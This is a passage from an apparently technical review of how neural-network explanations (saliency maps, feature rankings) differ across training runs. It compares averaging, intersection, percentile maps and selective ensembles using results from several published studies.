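Here inf g and sup g are the lowest and highest values of g, and c is a positive constant. The first expression is always at least c and the second is always at most −c, so the labels are correct. Adding a constant does not change a gradient. The construction multiplies ĥ by 2d(x)/ε wherever the distance d(x) to the boundary is less than ε/2. This factor falls to zero at the boundary, so the pieces meet there without a jump.

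For example, suppose x is a single number, h(x) = x, g(x) = sin(10x) and c = 0.1. Away from the boundary, ĥ(x) is sin(10x) + 1.1 for positive x and sin(10x) − 1.1 for negative x. Both functions give the same labels, but the gradient of h is always 1, while that of ĥ varies between −10 and 10. A larger constant would also make ĥ confident. With c = 5, a standard logistic output would give the chosen label a probability above 99% everywhere except near the boundary.

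The theorem shows that identical labels alone do not imply similar gradients. If two networks had identical raw outputs throughout a neighbourhood of an image, their gradients there would match, but a test set checks outputs only at separate points. The theorem does not show that training ever produces the kind of function it describes. It also applies to tasks on which every run gives nearly the same map, as the one-layer linear networks of Woerl and colleagues did.

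### Predictions and explanations across seeds

Black and colleagues trained networks from different starting weights, 500 for each of five tabular datasets and 200 for each of two image datasets. The tabular datasets cover credit risk in Germany and Taiwan, income (Adult), doses of the blood thinner warfarin, and brain-wave recordings with and without seizures. The image datasets are FashionMNIST, which contains pictures of clothing, and a set of images of colorectal cancer tissue.

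They then drew 24 networks at random for each tabular dataset and compared all 276 pairs. On German Credit, 57% of the test points received different labels from at least one pair. On the other datasets, including the image datasets, the share was between 4% and 10%. An appendix gives higher figures for the image datasets, 11.3% for FashionMNIST and 6.6% for the tissue samples. These shares depend on how many networks are compared, because each added network can disagree with the rest. With ten networks, about 45% of German Credit points lacked a unanimous label.

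Training runs on German Credit easily reach different solutions. The networks have about 17,000 weights, and the training set contains 700 people. Leaving one person out of the training data changed at least one prediction on 26% of the test points.

To compare explanations, the researchers ranked the input features by their gradients and correlated the rankings. As a baseline, they compared the rankings that one network gave for unrelated test points.

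| Dataset | Points with different labels | Rank correlation, same point, two networks | Rank correlation, unrelated points, one network |
|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 57.0% | 0.25 | 0.01 |
| Warfarin | 9.8% | 0.72 | 0.15 |
| Adult | 8.7% | 0.83 | 0.09 |
| Taiwanese Credit | 8.2% | 0.75 | 0.35 |
| Seizure | 6.0% | 0.32 | 0.29 |

Black and colleagues summarise these and similar measurements as showing that explanations of the same point were usually only two to three times as similar as explanations of unrelated points. The datasets vary too much for one figure to describe them, and the ratio is misleading where the baseline is near zero. On German Credit, the correlation was 25 times the baseline, but two networks shared on average only 1.35 of their five most important features.

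The seizure data are the clearest case of networks agreeing on the answer but not the reasons. The networks were 97% accurate and gave the same label to 94% of the recordings. Yet two networks' explanations of the same recording were hardly more alike than one network's explanations of two different recordings. The comparison includes pairs of networks that disagreed on the label, but too few to account for the result.

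The two image datasets gave opposite results. On FashionMNIST, two networks' maps of the same image had an SSIM of 0.25, while one network's maps of different images had an SSIM of 0.50. Like the SmoothGrad maps of chest X-rays, these maps seem to depend more on the network than on the image. For the tissue samples, the same comparisons gave 0.82 and 0.18. Those networks all started from weights pre-trained on ImageNet, which may explain much of their agreement.

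SHAP adds randomness of its own, so *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) varied the model's seed and the explainer's seed separately. The model's seed generally mattered more on small datasets such as German Credit, and the explainer's seed mattered more on two larger ones.

### A vote that can abstain

As a remedy, Black and colleagues propose selective ensembles, which give no answer when the runs are too divided. For each input, the procedure has four steps:

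1. Each of the K networks predicts a label, and the ensemble counts the votes for the two most common labels, n_A and n_B.
2. A two-sided binomial test calculates how likely a fair coin would be to split n = n_A + n_B votes at least this unevenly.
3. If this probability, the p-value, is at most a chosen level α, the ensemble returns the label with the most votes. Otherwise it abstains.
4. The explanation is the average of the networks' gradient maps for the majority label.

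When n_A is greater than n_B, the p-value is

p = 2 × [C(n, n_A) + C(n, n_A + 1) + … + C(n, n)] / 2ⁿ

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i votes out of n. If all n votes agree, this reduces to 2/2ⁿ. Five unanimous votes have a p-value of 2/32 = 0.0625, which is above the usual level of 0.05, so the ensemble abstains even though no network disagrees. Six unanimous votes have a p-value of 2/64 = 0.031, so the ensemble answers.

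An ensemble of five therefore never returns a prediction at the 5% level. The paper reports that ensembles of five, like the larger ones, never contradicted each other, but for five this is trivially true because they made no predictions. A researcher with only five runs needs a higher α, which weakens the guarantee.

The test requires a smaller share of the votes as the number of runs grows. It requires 9 of 10 votes (90%), 12 of 15 (80%), or 15 of 20 (75%), and the share approaches one half as more runs are added. An intersection of masks, by contrast, always requires every vote.

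The test guarantees a probability of at most α that the ensemble returns a label other than the most common one among all the networks the training procedure could produce. The most common label can still be wrong, because runs share errors.

The table shows how often the ensembles abstained at the 5% level. Ordinary majority votes of 20 networks always answer, so for comparison the last column gives the share of points on which those votes did not all agree.

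| Dataset | Abstention, 10 runs | Abstention, 20 runs | Disagreement between ordinary votes, 20 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 29.1% | 16.5% | 15.5% |
| FashionMNIST | 5.9% | 3.6% | 2.6% |
| Warfarin | 5.0% | 3.1% | 3.0% |
| Adult | 4.3% | 2.4% | 2.2% |
| Taiwanese Credit | 3.9% | 2.3% | 2.1% |
| Colorectal tissue | 3.2% | 1.9% | 1.0% |
| Seizure | 2.6% | 1.4% | 1.3% |

No two selective ensembles gave different labels to the same test point, although one could abstain where another answered. Contradictions should be rare, because two ensembles of ten contradict each other only if at least nine runs in one predict one label and at least nine in the other predict the opposite label. Even if the runs are evenly split on a point, this happens only about once in 4,300 comparisons.

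The selective ensemble achieves this consistency by abstaining roughly once for every point on which ordinary votes would have been inconsistent. On German Credit, an ordinary vote of 20 networks was right 74.7% of the time. The selective ensemble was right for 66.4% of all people, or about 80% of those it answered for. On the people it left out, the ordinary vote was right only about half the time, so abstaining lost little useful information.

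A person who applies for credit still needs a decision when the ensemble abstains. Black and colleagues acknowledge that getting no answer can be worse for someone than getting an inconsistent one, and they expect a human or another procedure to decide these cases. Abstention rates can also differ between age groups. With 20 networks, the German Credit ensembles abstained for 20.5% of younger people and 13.0% of older ones.

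### How much averaging helps the explanations

Averaging the maps roughly doubled the similarity of explanations on the main measures, according to Black and colleagues. They describe the increase as linear in the number of networks, but it must level off because a correlation cannot exceed 1. The correlation between averages of K maps follows from the formula for shared content given earlier. If single maps have a correlation of r, it is

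Kr / (1 + (K − 1)r)

Saliency maps from single runs on German Credit have a Pearson correlation of 0.28 with each other. The formula predicts a correlation of 0.66 between averages of five maps, 0.80 for ten and 0.89 for twenty, so the first few runs bring most of the gain.

In *Consistent Explanations in the Face of Model Indeterminacy via Ensembling*, Ley, Tang and colleagues (2023) trained 1,000 networks on each of five financial datasets, changing only the starting weights, and compared the five features that SmoothGrad ranked as most important. A feature counted as shared only if its score had the same sign in both rankings. On German Credit, two single networks shared 50% of these features, while two ensembles of four networks shared 69%. On HELOC, another credit-risk dataset, the share rose from 65% to 81%.

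The chance that all five features match, with the same signs, is much lower, though it rose from 1% to 9% on German Credit and from 6% to 25% on HELOC. If a bank used such an ensemble to give customers the five main reasons for a decision, retraining would therefore usually change the list, even though most of the reasons would stay the same.

Ley and colleagues also tried to reduce the number of training runs. They added random noise to the trained weights, or took extra networks from paths between two trained ones along which the loss stays almost constant. Using both techniques with the same four networks raised the chance of a complete match on HELOC from 25% to 55%. But these techniques also change the ensemble being explained. In their tests, explanations could keep becoming more alike as the noise increased, even after accuracy began to fall, so similarity alone is a poor guide to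 how much noise to add.

Abstaining can raise the measured similarity further, and did so markedly on German Credit. The increase comes from leaving out points with unstable explanations, and the remaining explanations are no more stable than before. Abstaining also misses many unstable explanations, because the binomial test uses only labels. When ten networks agree on an input's label, the input passes the test however much their maps differ, as most of the seizure recordings would.

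Disagreement about labels is generally a poor warning sign for unstable explanations, so checking for instability requires comparing the saliency maps directly. Brunet, Anderson and Zemel (2022) found in *Implications of Model Indeterminacy for Explanations of Automated Decisions* that nearly equivalent models can give inconsistent and even contradictory explanations. According to Ley and colleagues' summary of that work, neither differing predictions nor a model's uncertainty reliably indicates where this happens.

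### Comparing explanations only where labels agree

Two studies from 2026 exclude cases where runs disagree on the label. In *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues trained pools of 100 networks on three tabular and two image datasets. In each pool they varied the starting weights, the order of the examples, the dropout, or all three. They compared the most important features only between networks of similar accuracy that gave an input the same label.

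Explanations still differed between runs. On the tabular data, changing the starting weights generally reduced their overlap most, and changing all the sources of randomness at once had about the same effect. On the images, the sources differed much less in their effects, which is closer to what Summers and Dinneen found for predictions. The two sets of experiments used different architectures, so the type of data may not explain this difference.

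Two random selections of 10% of the features share 10% of their picks on average, however many features there are. Having more features only makes that share less variable. This counts against Apicella and colleagues' suggestion that chance agreement is more likely on images because the top 10% of features there includes hundreds of values.

Including only networks with accuracy very close to the best one's, rather than allowing a gap of up to three percentage points, hardly changed how much the image explanations overlapped. Choosing the most accurate runs therefore does not remove the need to compare their maps. The paper recommends reporting an average explanation with its standard deviation, or with the fraction of networks that rank each feature among the most important.

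The other study, *Sensivity of LLMs' Explanations to the Training Randomness* (Loncour, Bogaert and Standaert, 2026), examines language models that sort texts into two classes. For each dataset, the researchers fine-tuned 200 copies of a pre-trained model, RoBERTa for English or CamemBERT for French. The seed determined the order of the texts, the dropout and the starting weights of the final classification layers. From each set they selected models whose accuracies did not differ significantly, and kept only texts to which all these models gave the same label. They then scored each word with layer-wise relevance propagation, which involves no random sampling.

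They measure stability by correlating each model's word scores with the average scores of all the other models, then averaging these correlations. This gives higher values than comparing models in pairs, because the average of many models contains little noise. If two models' scores typically have a correlation of r, the measure is close to √r, so a stability of 0.7 corresponds to a correlation of only about 0.5 between two models.

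The first experiment used 10,000 ten-word sentences in two classes, which were alike except that one always contained the name "John" and the other "James". All 100 selected models classified the test sentences perfectly, and their explanations were almost identical, with nearly all the importance on the name. When the researchers shuffled the words in each sentence and fine-tuned new models, accuracy stayed at 100% but the stability of the explanations fell slightly. This drop was significant for 79 of the 80 texts compared.

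In the second experiment, a random word replaced "James", so only the absence of "John" identified the second class. The models still learned the task perfectly. Stability remained high for sentences with "John" but fell to about 0.7 for the others. The attribution method can score only words that are present, so it cannot highlight a missing name. The models instead spread importance over other words in different ways. Saliency maps may have a similar problem when a classifier labels an X-ray as healthy, because there is no sign of disease to highlight.

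The stability of explanations differed most between two real tasks. Explanations were more stable for models that separated astrophysics abstracts from number theory abstracts (99.8% accuracy) than for models that separated news from opinion in French-language press articles (about 96%). Loncour and colleagues think the scientific fields are easier to tell apart by individual words. The press articles were also more than twice as long and in another language, which required a different pre-trained model, so the experiment cannot isolate the effect of the task.

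Bogaert, de Marneffe and colleagues (2024) found large differences in an earlier study of the press articles, *Explanation sensitivity to the randomness of large language models*. They fine-tuned 200 CamemBERT models, whose explanations had correlations of about 0.15 for one news text and 0.39 for another. Restricting the comparison to models of similar accuracy changed these figures little. All the models in one example classified the article correctly, but two seeds gave maps that emphasised punctuation and conjunctions, while a third emphasised political actors such as the government and the European Union.

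## Applying both rules to the same saliency maps

Researchers usually intersect masks and average saliency maps, so a difference between the results could come from the type of map or from the rule for combining runs. Applying both rules to the same saliency maps separates these explanations. Intersection needs a threshold to turn saliency maps into masks, and the result can change completely depending on whether the threshold is applied before or after the runs are combined.

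### An example with three runs

Suppose three training runs give two pixels the following scores, and all other pixels score 0 in every run.

| Pixel | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Mean | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 0.33 | 0 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.30 | 0.3 |

Averaging the maps and thresholding the average at 0.32 keeps only pixel A, while thresholding each map at 0.25 and intersecting the three masks keeps only pixel B.

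The average depends on a pixel's total score over all runs, so a pixel that scores s in one of K runs and 0 in the others has the same average as a pixel that scores s/K in every run. The intersection depends only on whether the pixel's lowest score passes the cut-off. It would still exclude A if A scored 100 in run 1. If B scored 0.2 in a single run, the intersection would exclude it too, although its mean would only fall from 0.30 to 0.27.

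Both results can be correct because the two rules measure different things. If the three networks form an ensemble that averages their outputs, and the attribution method is linear, A contributes slightly more than B to the ensemble's output. But B is the only pixel that matters in all three networks.

The contradiction also depends on using different cut-offs. A pixel's lowest score is never above its mean, so with the same cut-off for both rules, every pixel in the intersection also passes in the average map. At 0.25, averaging keeps A and B while the intersection keeps only B. At 0.32, averaging keeps A and the intersection is empty. It is fairer to let each rule keep the same number of pixels, because with a shared cut-off the intersection can never mark more pixels than the average. If each rule keeps one pixel, A still ranks first in the average map and B ranks first in the map of lowest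 scores, so the two rules do rank these pixels differently.

With binary masks, this difference disappears, because cutting their mean (the vote share) at 1 gives the intersection.

### Thresholds and rescaling

Rescaling can reverse the ranking in the average map. The highest score is 1.0 in run 1 and 0.3 in the other two runs. Dividing each map by its highest score leaves A's mean at 0.33 but raises B's to (0.3 + 1 + 1)/3 = 0.77, so averaging now ranks B first as well. The intersection depends on how the researcher sets the cut-off. Keeping the top 10% of pixels in each map gives the same masks before and after rescaling, because dividing by a positive number doesn't change the pixels' order. A fixed cut-off can give different masks. For example, on the rescaled maps, a cut-off of 0.5 keeps only A in run 1 and only B in the other runs, so the intersection is empty.

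The overlap between runs also depends on the threshold. When Apicella and colleagues measured it for the top 5%, 10%, 20% and 25% of features, the amount of overlap changed, but the comparison between sources of randomness stayed broadly the same. A researcher who tries several thresholds can therefore probably tell which of two training procedures gives more consistent maps, but should report any overlap figure with its threshold.

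*Deep Learning–Guided Retinal Vascular Morphometric Quantification in Cerebral Autosomal Dominant Arteriopathy* rescaled the saliency maps of five cross-validation networks to the range from 0 to 1, averaged them, and then thresholded the average map by keeping its top 10%. The study then intersected this region with masks of the blood vessels in mouse retinas. This intersection limits the analysis to vessels and does not require the five networks to agree.

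Some rules fall between averaging and intersecting. To keep positive and negative scores from cancelling in the mean, *When Can You Trust Your Explanations?* (2024) combines the rankings from several attribution methods and adds a 15% penalty for each method that disagrees about a feature's sign. The penalty makes the feature rank as less important but doesn't remove it. The same penalty could be applied when combining training runs instead of attribution methods.

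### Percentile maps

Bykov and colleagues use a less strict version of the intersection. For each pixel, their intersection map shows the 5th percentile of the scores from all runs, the score that about 5% of runs fall below. Their union map shows the 95th percentile. Both are quantile maps.

Thresholding a quantile map gives the same result as a vote among the runs. If the 5th percentile of 100 scores is the fifth-lowest score, it passes a cut-off only when at least 96 runs pass. The quantile map therefore gives the result of this vote for any cut-off, so a researcher can choose the cut-off after combining the runs. Quantile maps also stabilize as more runs are added, unlike a strict intersection.

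With few runs, a low percentile is as strict as an intersection. Under Chen and colleagues' definition, the 5% quantile of 20 or fewer runs is the lowest score. With very few runs, that score is also a poor estimate of the true 5th percentile. If there are no ties, a new run is equally likely to take any position in the ranking, so it scores below the lowest of K earlier runs with probability 1/(K + 1). This probability is 17% for five runs and falls to 5% only with 19 runs.

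Chen and colleagues tested the same principle with five networks by checking how often the score from one network lay between the lowest and highest scores from the other four. The expected share is 3/5, and they measured 60.1%. The range over a handful of runs is therefore a fairly weak predictor of the next run's score.

Even with many runs, a low percentile is harder to estimate than a mean. For normally distributed scores, the standard error of the 5th percentile is about 2.1 times that of the mean, so estimating it with the same precision takes about 4.5 times as many runs. At each pixel, an intersection map from 100 runs is about as precise as an average map from 22.

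### Digits on photographs

Bykov and colleagues tested their maps on images where the location of the relevant object is known. They placed handwritten digits on random photographs, which contain no information about the digit, so a network that has learned the task should rely on the digit. They trained 100 copies of LeNet, a small convolutional network, each from different random starting weights. For each of 10,000 test images, they computed one map per network using a form of layer-wise relevance propagation, which gives positive and negative scores.

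They used two measures. One is the share of a map's total positive score that lies on the digit. The other is the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which equals the probability that a random pixel on the digit scores higher than a random pixel in the background. The journal version of September 2025 gives these results for the 100 networks:

| Map | Share of positive score on the digit | AUC |
|---|---|---|
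| Random scores | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Intersection (5th percentile) | 1.00 | 0.16 |
| Average | 0.94 | 0.50 |
| Union (95th percentile) | 0.77 | 0.88 |
| UAI+ | 0.90 | 0.79 |

For each pixel, UAI+ records the share of runs in which the pixel's score exceeds 5% of the largest positive score in any run.

Nearly all of the intersection map's positive score lies on the digit. This share doesn't measure how much of the digit the map covers, because a map whose only positive pixel was on the digit would also have a share of 1.00. The union map puts almost a quarter of its positive score on the background. Chau and colleagues found a similar trade-off for the union of segmentation masks, which raised sensitivity to 0.892 but increased false volume.

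The intersection's AUC of 0.16 is much worse than random. Bykov and colleagues attribute this to the map not covering the whole object, but poor coverage alone cannot push the AUC below 0.5. If a tenth of the digit's pixels had positive scores and all other pixels in the image scored exactly 0, the AUC would be 0.55.

A better explanation follows from the definition of a percentile, although the paper does not give it. If a pixel's scores are roughly normal with mean μ and standard deviation σ, then

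5th percentile ≈ μ − 1.645σ

95th percentile ≈ μ + 1.645σ

The intersection map therefore subtracts a penalty for variation between runs. In networks that rely on the digit, its pixels have large scores, which vary more than the small scores in the background. Suppose a digit pixel has a mean of 0.2 and a standard deviation of 0.5, while a background pixel has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.1. Their 5th percentiles are −0.62 and −0.16, so the digit pixel ranks lower despite its higher mean. Their 95th percentiles are 1.02 and 0.16, so the digit pixel ranks higher by that measure.

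The AUC values support this derivation. If every pixel's scores were symmetric around zero, the union map would be the negative of the intersection map, and the two AUCs would add up to 1. The actual sum is 1.04, so much of the union's high AUC probably reflects how strongly scores vary on the digit. A map of standard deviations alone might score nearly as high. The AUC is therefore poor evidence that the union map is a better explanation.

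The average map's AUC of 0.50 is misleading too. A random map has the same AUC, but only 25% of its positive score is on the digit, compared with 94% for the average map. The average map can have both a high share and a low AUC if it gives large positive scores to some parts of the digit and large negative scores to others. Setting negative scores to zero before computing the AUC would remove most of these problems. UAI+ does something similar by giving the same value to all pixels that never pass its cut-off, and its AUC is 0.79.

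### One network instead of one hundred

Bykov and colleagues repeated the test with two ways of sampling many networks from a single training run. With dropout, the results were close to those for separate runs. The intersection map had 99% of its positive score on the digit, the average 91% and the union 87%. The other method, a Laplace approximation, adds random variation to the trained weights according to how sharply the loss rises around them. With this method, the intersection had 78% of its positive score on the digit, less than the average's 85%.

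The standard deviation of the Laplace result is 0.41, almost exactly what it would be if the share were 1 for 78% of the images and 0 for the rest. The problem may be that the intersection map contained no positive scores in about a fifth of the images and so received a zero for them. If so, the intersection was still very accurate whenever it marked anything. An average over images doesn't distinguish empty maps from inaccurate ones, so studies that use intersections should also report how many are empty.

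In one dropout example, the intersection map for an ImageNet photograph of a cat highlighted the eyes and nose. The average covered almost the whole cat but not the whiskers, and the union added the whiskers.

Neither rule shows whether the runs fall into distinct groups. If half of the runs rely on one part of an object and half on another, the average shows both parts at half strength and the intersection shows neither. Bykov and colleagues therefore also sorted the maps into clusters and averaged each cluster. For one picture of trousers, maps sampled with dropout formed seven clusters with visibly different patterns. Bykov and colleagues caution that the clusters may not correspond to different solutions, since a clustering algorithm can split even continuous variation into groups.

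### Cancer tissue

The same researchers applied percentile maps to 22,302 image patches from 200 lung cancer cases. They trained one VGG-16 network, which distinguished cancer from other tissue with 87% accuracy, and used dropout to sample its maps. Pathologists had marked individual cancer cells in some of the images. The table shows how well the maps located these cells.

| Map | AUC |
|---|---|
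| 1st percentile | 0.596 |
| 5th percentile | 0.614 |
| 25th percentile | 0.654 |
| 50th percentile | 0.682 |
| 75th percentile | 0.703 |
| 95th percentile | 0.718 |
| 99th percentile | 0.720 |
| Average | 0.664 |
| Same network without dropout sampling | 0.653 |

The AUC rises with every step, but all the values are above 0.5. The researchers thresholded the maps before computing the AUC. This probably removed the penalty for strongly negative scores, a penalty that lowered the intersection's AUC on the digits.

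The AUC is 0.056 higher with the 99th percentile than with the average, and its standard deviation between images is about 0.17. Each percentile was tested on the same images, so this variation does not make the gain unreliable. However, the study doesn't report how consistently the high percentiles did better. It also doesn't report the share of positive score on the cancer cells, the measure on which the intersection did best for digits.

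Bykov and colleagues suggest that low percentiles could direct pathologists to the most certain regions and high percentiles could help them avoid missing small tumours. They did not test this with pathologists. All the maps are dropout samples from one network, so the gap between low and high percentiles would probably be wider with separate training runs.

### Electrical signals with known disturbances

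Chen and colleagues also compared the average with quantiles over their five training runs on simulated electrical signals. The table gives results from occlusion maps for the seven types of disturbance that are hard to locate. To calculate the IoU, they selected the n highest-scoring time points, where n is the number of time points in the disturbance.

| Map | IoU | Share of score inside the disturbance |
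|---|---|---|
| Single network | 0.257 | 0.173 |
| Average | 0.299 | 0.147 |
| 5% quantile (lowest of five) | 0.273 | 0.193 |
| 25% quantile (second lowest) | 0.282 | 0.182 |
| 50% quantile (median) | 0.265 | 0.164 |
| 75% quantile (second highest) | 0.224 | 0.154 |
| 95% quantile (highest) | 0.251 | 0.135 |

Averaging the saliency maps gives the highest IoU, while taking the lowest score across the networks puts the largest share of the total score inside the disturbance. Chen and colleagues explain that the networks agree about the core of a disturbance but disagree about where it begins and ends. Taking the lowest score removes the disputed edges and concentrates the remaining score in the core. But the IoU calculation always selects a fixed number of time points, so it replaces the missing edges with points that may lie outside the disturbance.

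Measuring the share of the score that falls inside the disturbance also puts averaging at a disadvantage. When no scores are negative, the average map's share is a weighted mean of the single runs' shares, with each run weighted by its total score, so it cannot be higher than the best single run's share. Taking the lowest score can produce a higher share because it removes false marks that appear in different places in different runs.

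The best rule also varied with the type of disturbance. For oscillatory transients, taking the lowest score gave an IoU of 0.638, and averaging gave 0.601. For spikes, taking the highest score worked best, with an IoU of 0.213, compared with 0.123 for averaging and 0.084 for the lowest score. Spikes are so short that some networks may miss them, in which case a rule that requires agreement misses them too. For swells, averaging and taking the lowest score gave similar results (0.773 and 0.765), while taking the highest score gave only 0.449.

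For interruptions, a map of disagreement between the networks located the disturbance better than any map of importance. This map, which divides the standard deviation at each time point by the average score, had an IoU of 0.332, compared with 0.105 for the average map. In the paper's example, the networks disagreed most near the transition. Across all seven disturbance types, however, the disagreement map had an IoU of only 0.142, so disagreement is not a good way to find disturbances in general.

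The attribution method affected the share of the score inside the disturbance more than the rule did. The share ranged from 14% to 19% for averages and quantiles of occlusion maps, compared with 41% for averaged LIME maps and 40% for averaged Grad-CAM maps. However, the averaged LIME and Grad-CAM maps both had a lower IoU than averaged occlusion maps. A researcher who mainly wants a concentrated map may therefore gain more from changing the attribution method than from replacing the average with an intersection.

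Averaging over runs also doesn't make a map robust to changes in the input. Chen and colleagues added noise to signals of the seven hard types, at a signal-to-noise ratio of 20 decibels, and the average maps before and after had a correlation of only 0.11. The correlation was 0.66 when they made the signals 5% stronger, and about 0.82, after realignment, when they shifted the signals by four time points.

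Chen and colleagues also define an agreement set, which contains every time point whose score exceeds a cut-off in at least a chosen share of the runs. Requiring all runs gives the intersection of the thresholded maps. They left it to future work to measure how well these sets locate disturbances, so the lowest-score map is the closest thing to an intersection in their experiments.

### Consensus across architectures

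In *Cross-model consensus of explanations and beyond for image classification models*, Li, Xiong and colleagues (2023) combined saliency maps from networks with different architectures instead of repeated runs of one architecture. They used 81 networks trained on ImageNet and 85 adapted to a set of bird photographs. Their method, which they call voting, rescales the maps and averages them rather than counting votes.

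The rescaling depends on the attribution method. For SmoothGrad, Li and colleagues rescale each map so that its lowest score is 0 and its highest is 1. For LIME, they square each score and divide it by the square root of the sum of the map's squared scores. In the three-run example, the SmoothGrad formula gives B the higher consensus score, 0.77 against 0.33. The LIME formula gives A the higher score, 0.32 against 0.23, because squaring gives more weight to a single high score. Squaring also makes negative scores positive, so evidence against the class counts as much as evidence for it.

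On the bird photographs, the consensus map matched the birds' outlines better than any of the 85 individual networks did, with both attribution methods. A consensus of about 15 randomly chosen networks did nearly as well as all 85. Li and colleagues argue that such a consensus explains the data rather than any particular model. Combining architectures also reduces variation due to architecture, which combining seeds alone does not.

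A close match with the outline doesn't show that the map is a faithful explanation, since classifiers may also rely on the background. The researchers mainly used images with one object. In an example with several objects, the consensus matched the outlines only partly. They also did not intersect the maps, so the study shows that averaging improves on single networks but not whether it improves on intersection.

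### Minimum, maximum and mean over attribution methods

*NormEnsembleXAI* (Hryniewska-Guzik, Sawicki and Biecek, 2024) is the closest comparison of combination rules on ordinary photographs. It applied twelve attribution methods to one ResNet-18 network, so the maps differ in method, not in seed or architecture. It combined the maps by taking the minimum, mean or maximum at each pixel. The minimum corresponds to an intersection and the maximum to a union. It also tested three ways of putting the maps on a common scale. The table shows how often the highest-scoring pixel of the combined map lay on the object.

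| Rescaling | Minimum | Mean | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subtract the mean, divide by the standard deviation | 0.638 | 0.790 | 0.670 |
| Subtract the median, divide by the interquartile range | 0.635 | 0.700 | 0.750 |
| Divide by the standard deviation only | 0.570 | 0.790 | 0.660 |

The minimum did worst under all three kinds of rescaling and scored below 0.720, the average for the single methods. One poor map is enough to spoil a minimum, just as one blank mask empties an intersection. The twelve methods included Guided Backpropagation, whose maps depend little on what the network has learned, and a pixel could score high in the minimum only if it also scored high in this method's map. Maps from repeated runs of one attribution method should be more alike in quality, so the minimum might do better with them.

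Two of the three kinds of rescaling can also change the meaning of a score. Subtracting a mean of 0.3 turns a positive score of 0.1 into −0.2, so a pixel that supports the class appears to count against it. Hryniewska-Guzik and colleagues warn about this change of sign. It affects a minimum directly, because the changed score may become the lowest one.

Xu, Anguita and colleagues, in *Ensembling Post-Hoc Image Explanations*, compared averaging with rules that combine rankings, again over different attribution methods. They used ten methods to rank small patches of each image, then covered the 20 highest-ranked patches. If the ranking is good, covering them should lower the classifier's accuracy. For ResNet-18 on ImageNet, combining all ten methods was slightly worse than using the best one. Accuracy fell to 0.34 with the best single method, 0.35 with the Borda count, which adds up ranks,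 and 0.37 with simple averaging.

Xu and colleagues selected subsets of the methods whose disagreements fit the statistical assumptions behind the Borda count. Applying the count after this selection lowered accuracy to 0.31. The published comparison does not include simple averaging over the selected methods, so the improvement may come from leaving out poor explanations rather than from how the rest were combined. Xu and colleagues also trained separate networks on different parts of the data to make the explanations more independent, but report no meaningful difference from training every network on the same data.

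### Counting how often a pixel is important

A pixel's scores can vary widely and the pixel can still be important every time. *REPEAT* (Wickstrøm, Brüsch and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which scores above 2 count as important. Pixels scoring 5.6 ± 0.1 and 5.6 ± 1.2 are then both almost certainly important, although the second varies much more. A standard deviation map would mark the second pixel as uncertain, while both pixels would have a vote share of 1.

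REPEAT makes such a decision for each pixel in each map, counting it as 1 if its score passes a threshold and 0 if it doesn't. It uses one trained network and repeats an attribution method that covers random parts of the image, so only the random sampling varies. Wickstrøm and colleagues set the threshold for each of ten maps at that map's mean score, which worked best among four automatic thresholds. If p is the probability that a pixel passes, its uncertainty is p(1 − p), which is highest at p = 0.5 and zero when all the maps agree.

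In the final calculation, however, REPEAT weights the votes before averaging them to get p. It multiplies each vote by the pixel's score divided by the highest score in that map. If a pixel passes in all ten maps with half of the highest score each time, p is 0.5 and the uncertainty is 0.25, the maximum, even though the maps agree completely. Keeping the vote share and the average score as two separate maps would avoid this problem. The two maps would also work for repeated training runs, where the vote share would show how many networks rely on a pixel.

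### Masks and saliency maps from the same task

No published study seems to have intersected segmentation masks and averaged saliency maps over repeated runs of the same task, so the comparison relies on the indirect evidence above. Researchers could test it directly by training ten segmentation networks and ten classifiers on the same images and applying both rules to both sets of maps. They could keep the same number of pixels each time, then compare each combined region with an expert outline and with the region from another ten runs. This would show how much of the difference comes from the rule and how much from the type of map.

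The study that comes closest uses averaging and intersection at different stages. Jelitzki, Reichenbach and Windberger (2026), in *Decision processes in 3D structural MRI schizophrenia classification evaluated with saliency maps*, trained seven architectures on brain scans of 101 people with schizophrenia and 91 healthy people. The architectures did not differ significantly in accuracy, but four placed too much of their Grad-CAM score outside the brain. The researchers excluded these four and a fifth whose maps did not clearly distinguish the two groups.

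For each of the two remaining architectures, they averaged the maps within each group and tested where the groups differed. They then took the 1% of voxels with the strongest differences for each architecture, but the two sets had no voxels in common. So they relaxed the threshold, intersected the much larger regions where each architecture showed a significant difference, and kept the top 1% of the overlap.

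Loosening the threshold after finding an empty intersection makes some overlap much more likely, so the final region is weak evidence of agreement. The anatomical agreement is somewhat more informative, because two areas in the right frontal lobe appeared in both architectures' results and in the intersection, even though the strongest individual voxels did not coincide. Since the maps came from one network per architecture, the study can't show whether the voxels differed because of the architectures or because of ordinary variation between training runs.

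## What agreement and disagreement between runs can show

When ten training runs all highlight the same part of an image, it is tempting to conclude that this part matters for the task. That conclusion rests on three steps:

1. The runs differ only in chance factors, such as their starting weights and the order of the training examples.
2. A feature that every run highlights is therefore not due to chance.
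3. So the feature reflects the data or the task.

### The argument from agreement

The first step holds if researchers change nothing but the seed.

Agreement between only a few runs can be due to chance. If each map independently marked a random 10% of the 50,176 pixels in a 224 × 224 image, about 50 pixels would be marked in all of three maps, but on average fewer than one in all of five. A pixel that every run has marked so far may also be missed by later runs. If ten out of ten runs mark a pixel, we can conclude with 95% confidence only that at least 74% of runs would mark it. Thirty out of thirty raises this lower bound to 90%. These bounds apply to a pixel chosen in advance. Pixels selected from thousands because every run marked them will tend to seem more consistent than they are.

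The third step is the weakest. The runs share their training data, architecture, settings and attribution method, and often their pre-trained weights. Any of these can make the same feature appear in every map. Agreement rules out the seed as the cause but does not show which of the shared factors is responsible. Adding runs does not help, because they share the same factors.

The biologist Richard Levins wrote in 1966 that truth is "the intersection of independent lies". In *How can we trust opaque systems?*, Schuster and Boge (2025) apply this idea to explanations of neural networks. They argue that agreement is convincing when it comes from methods that are not prone to the same kinds of error. Runs with different seeds are statistically independent, but they are prone to most of the same errors.

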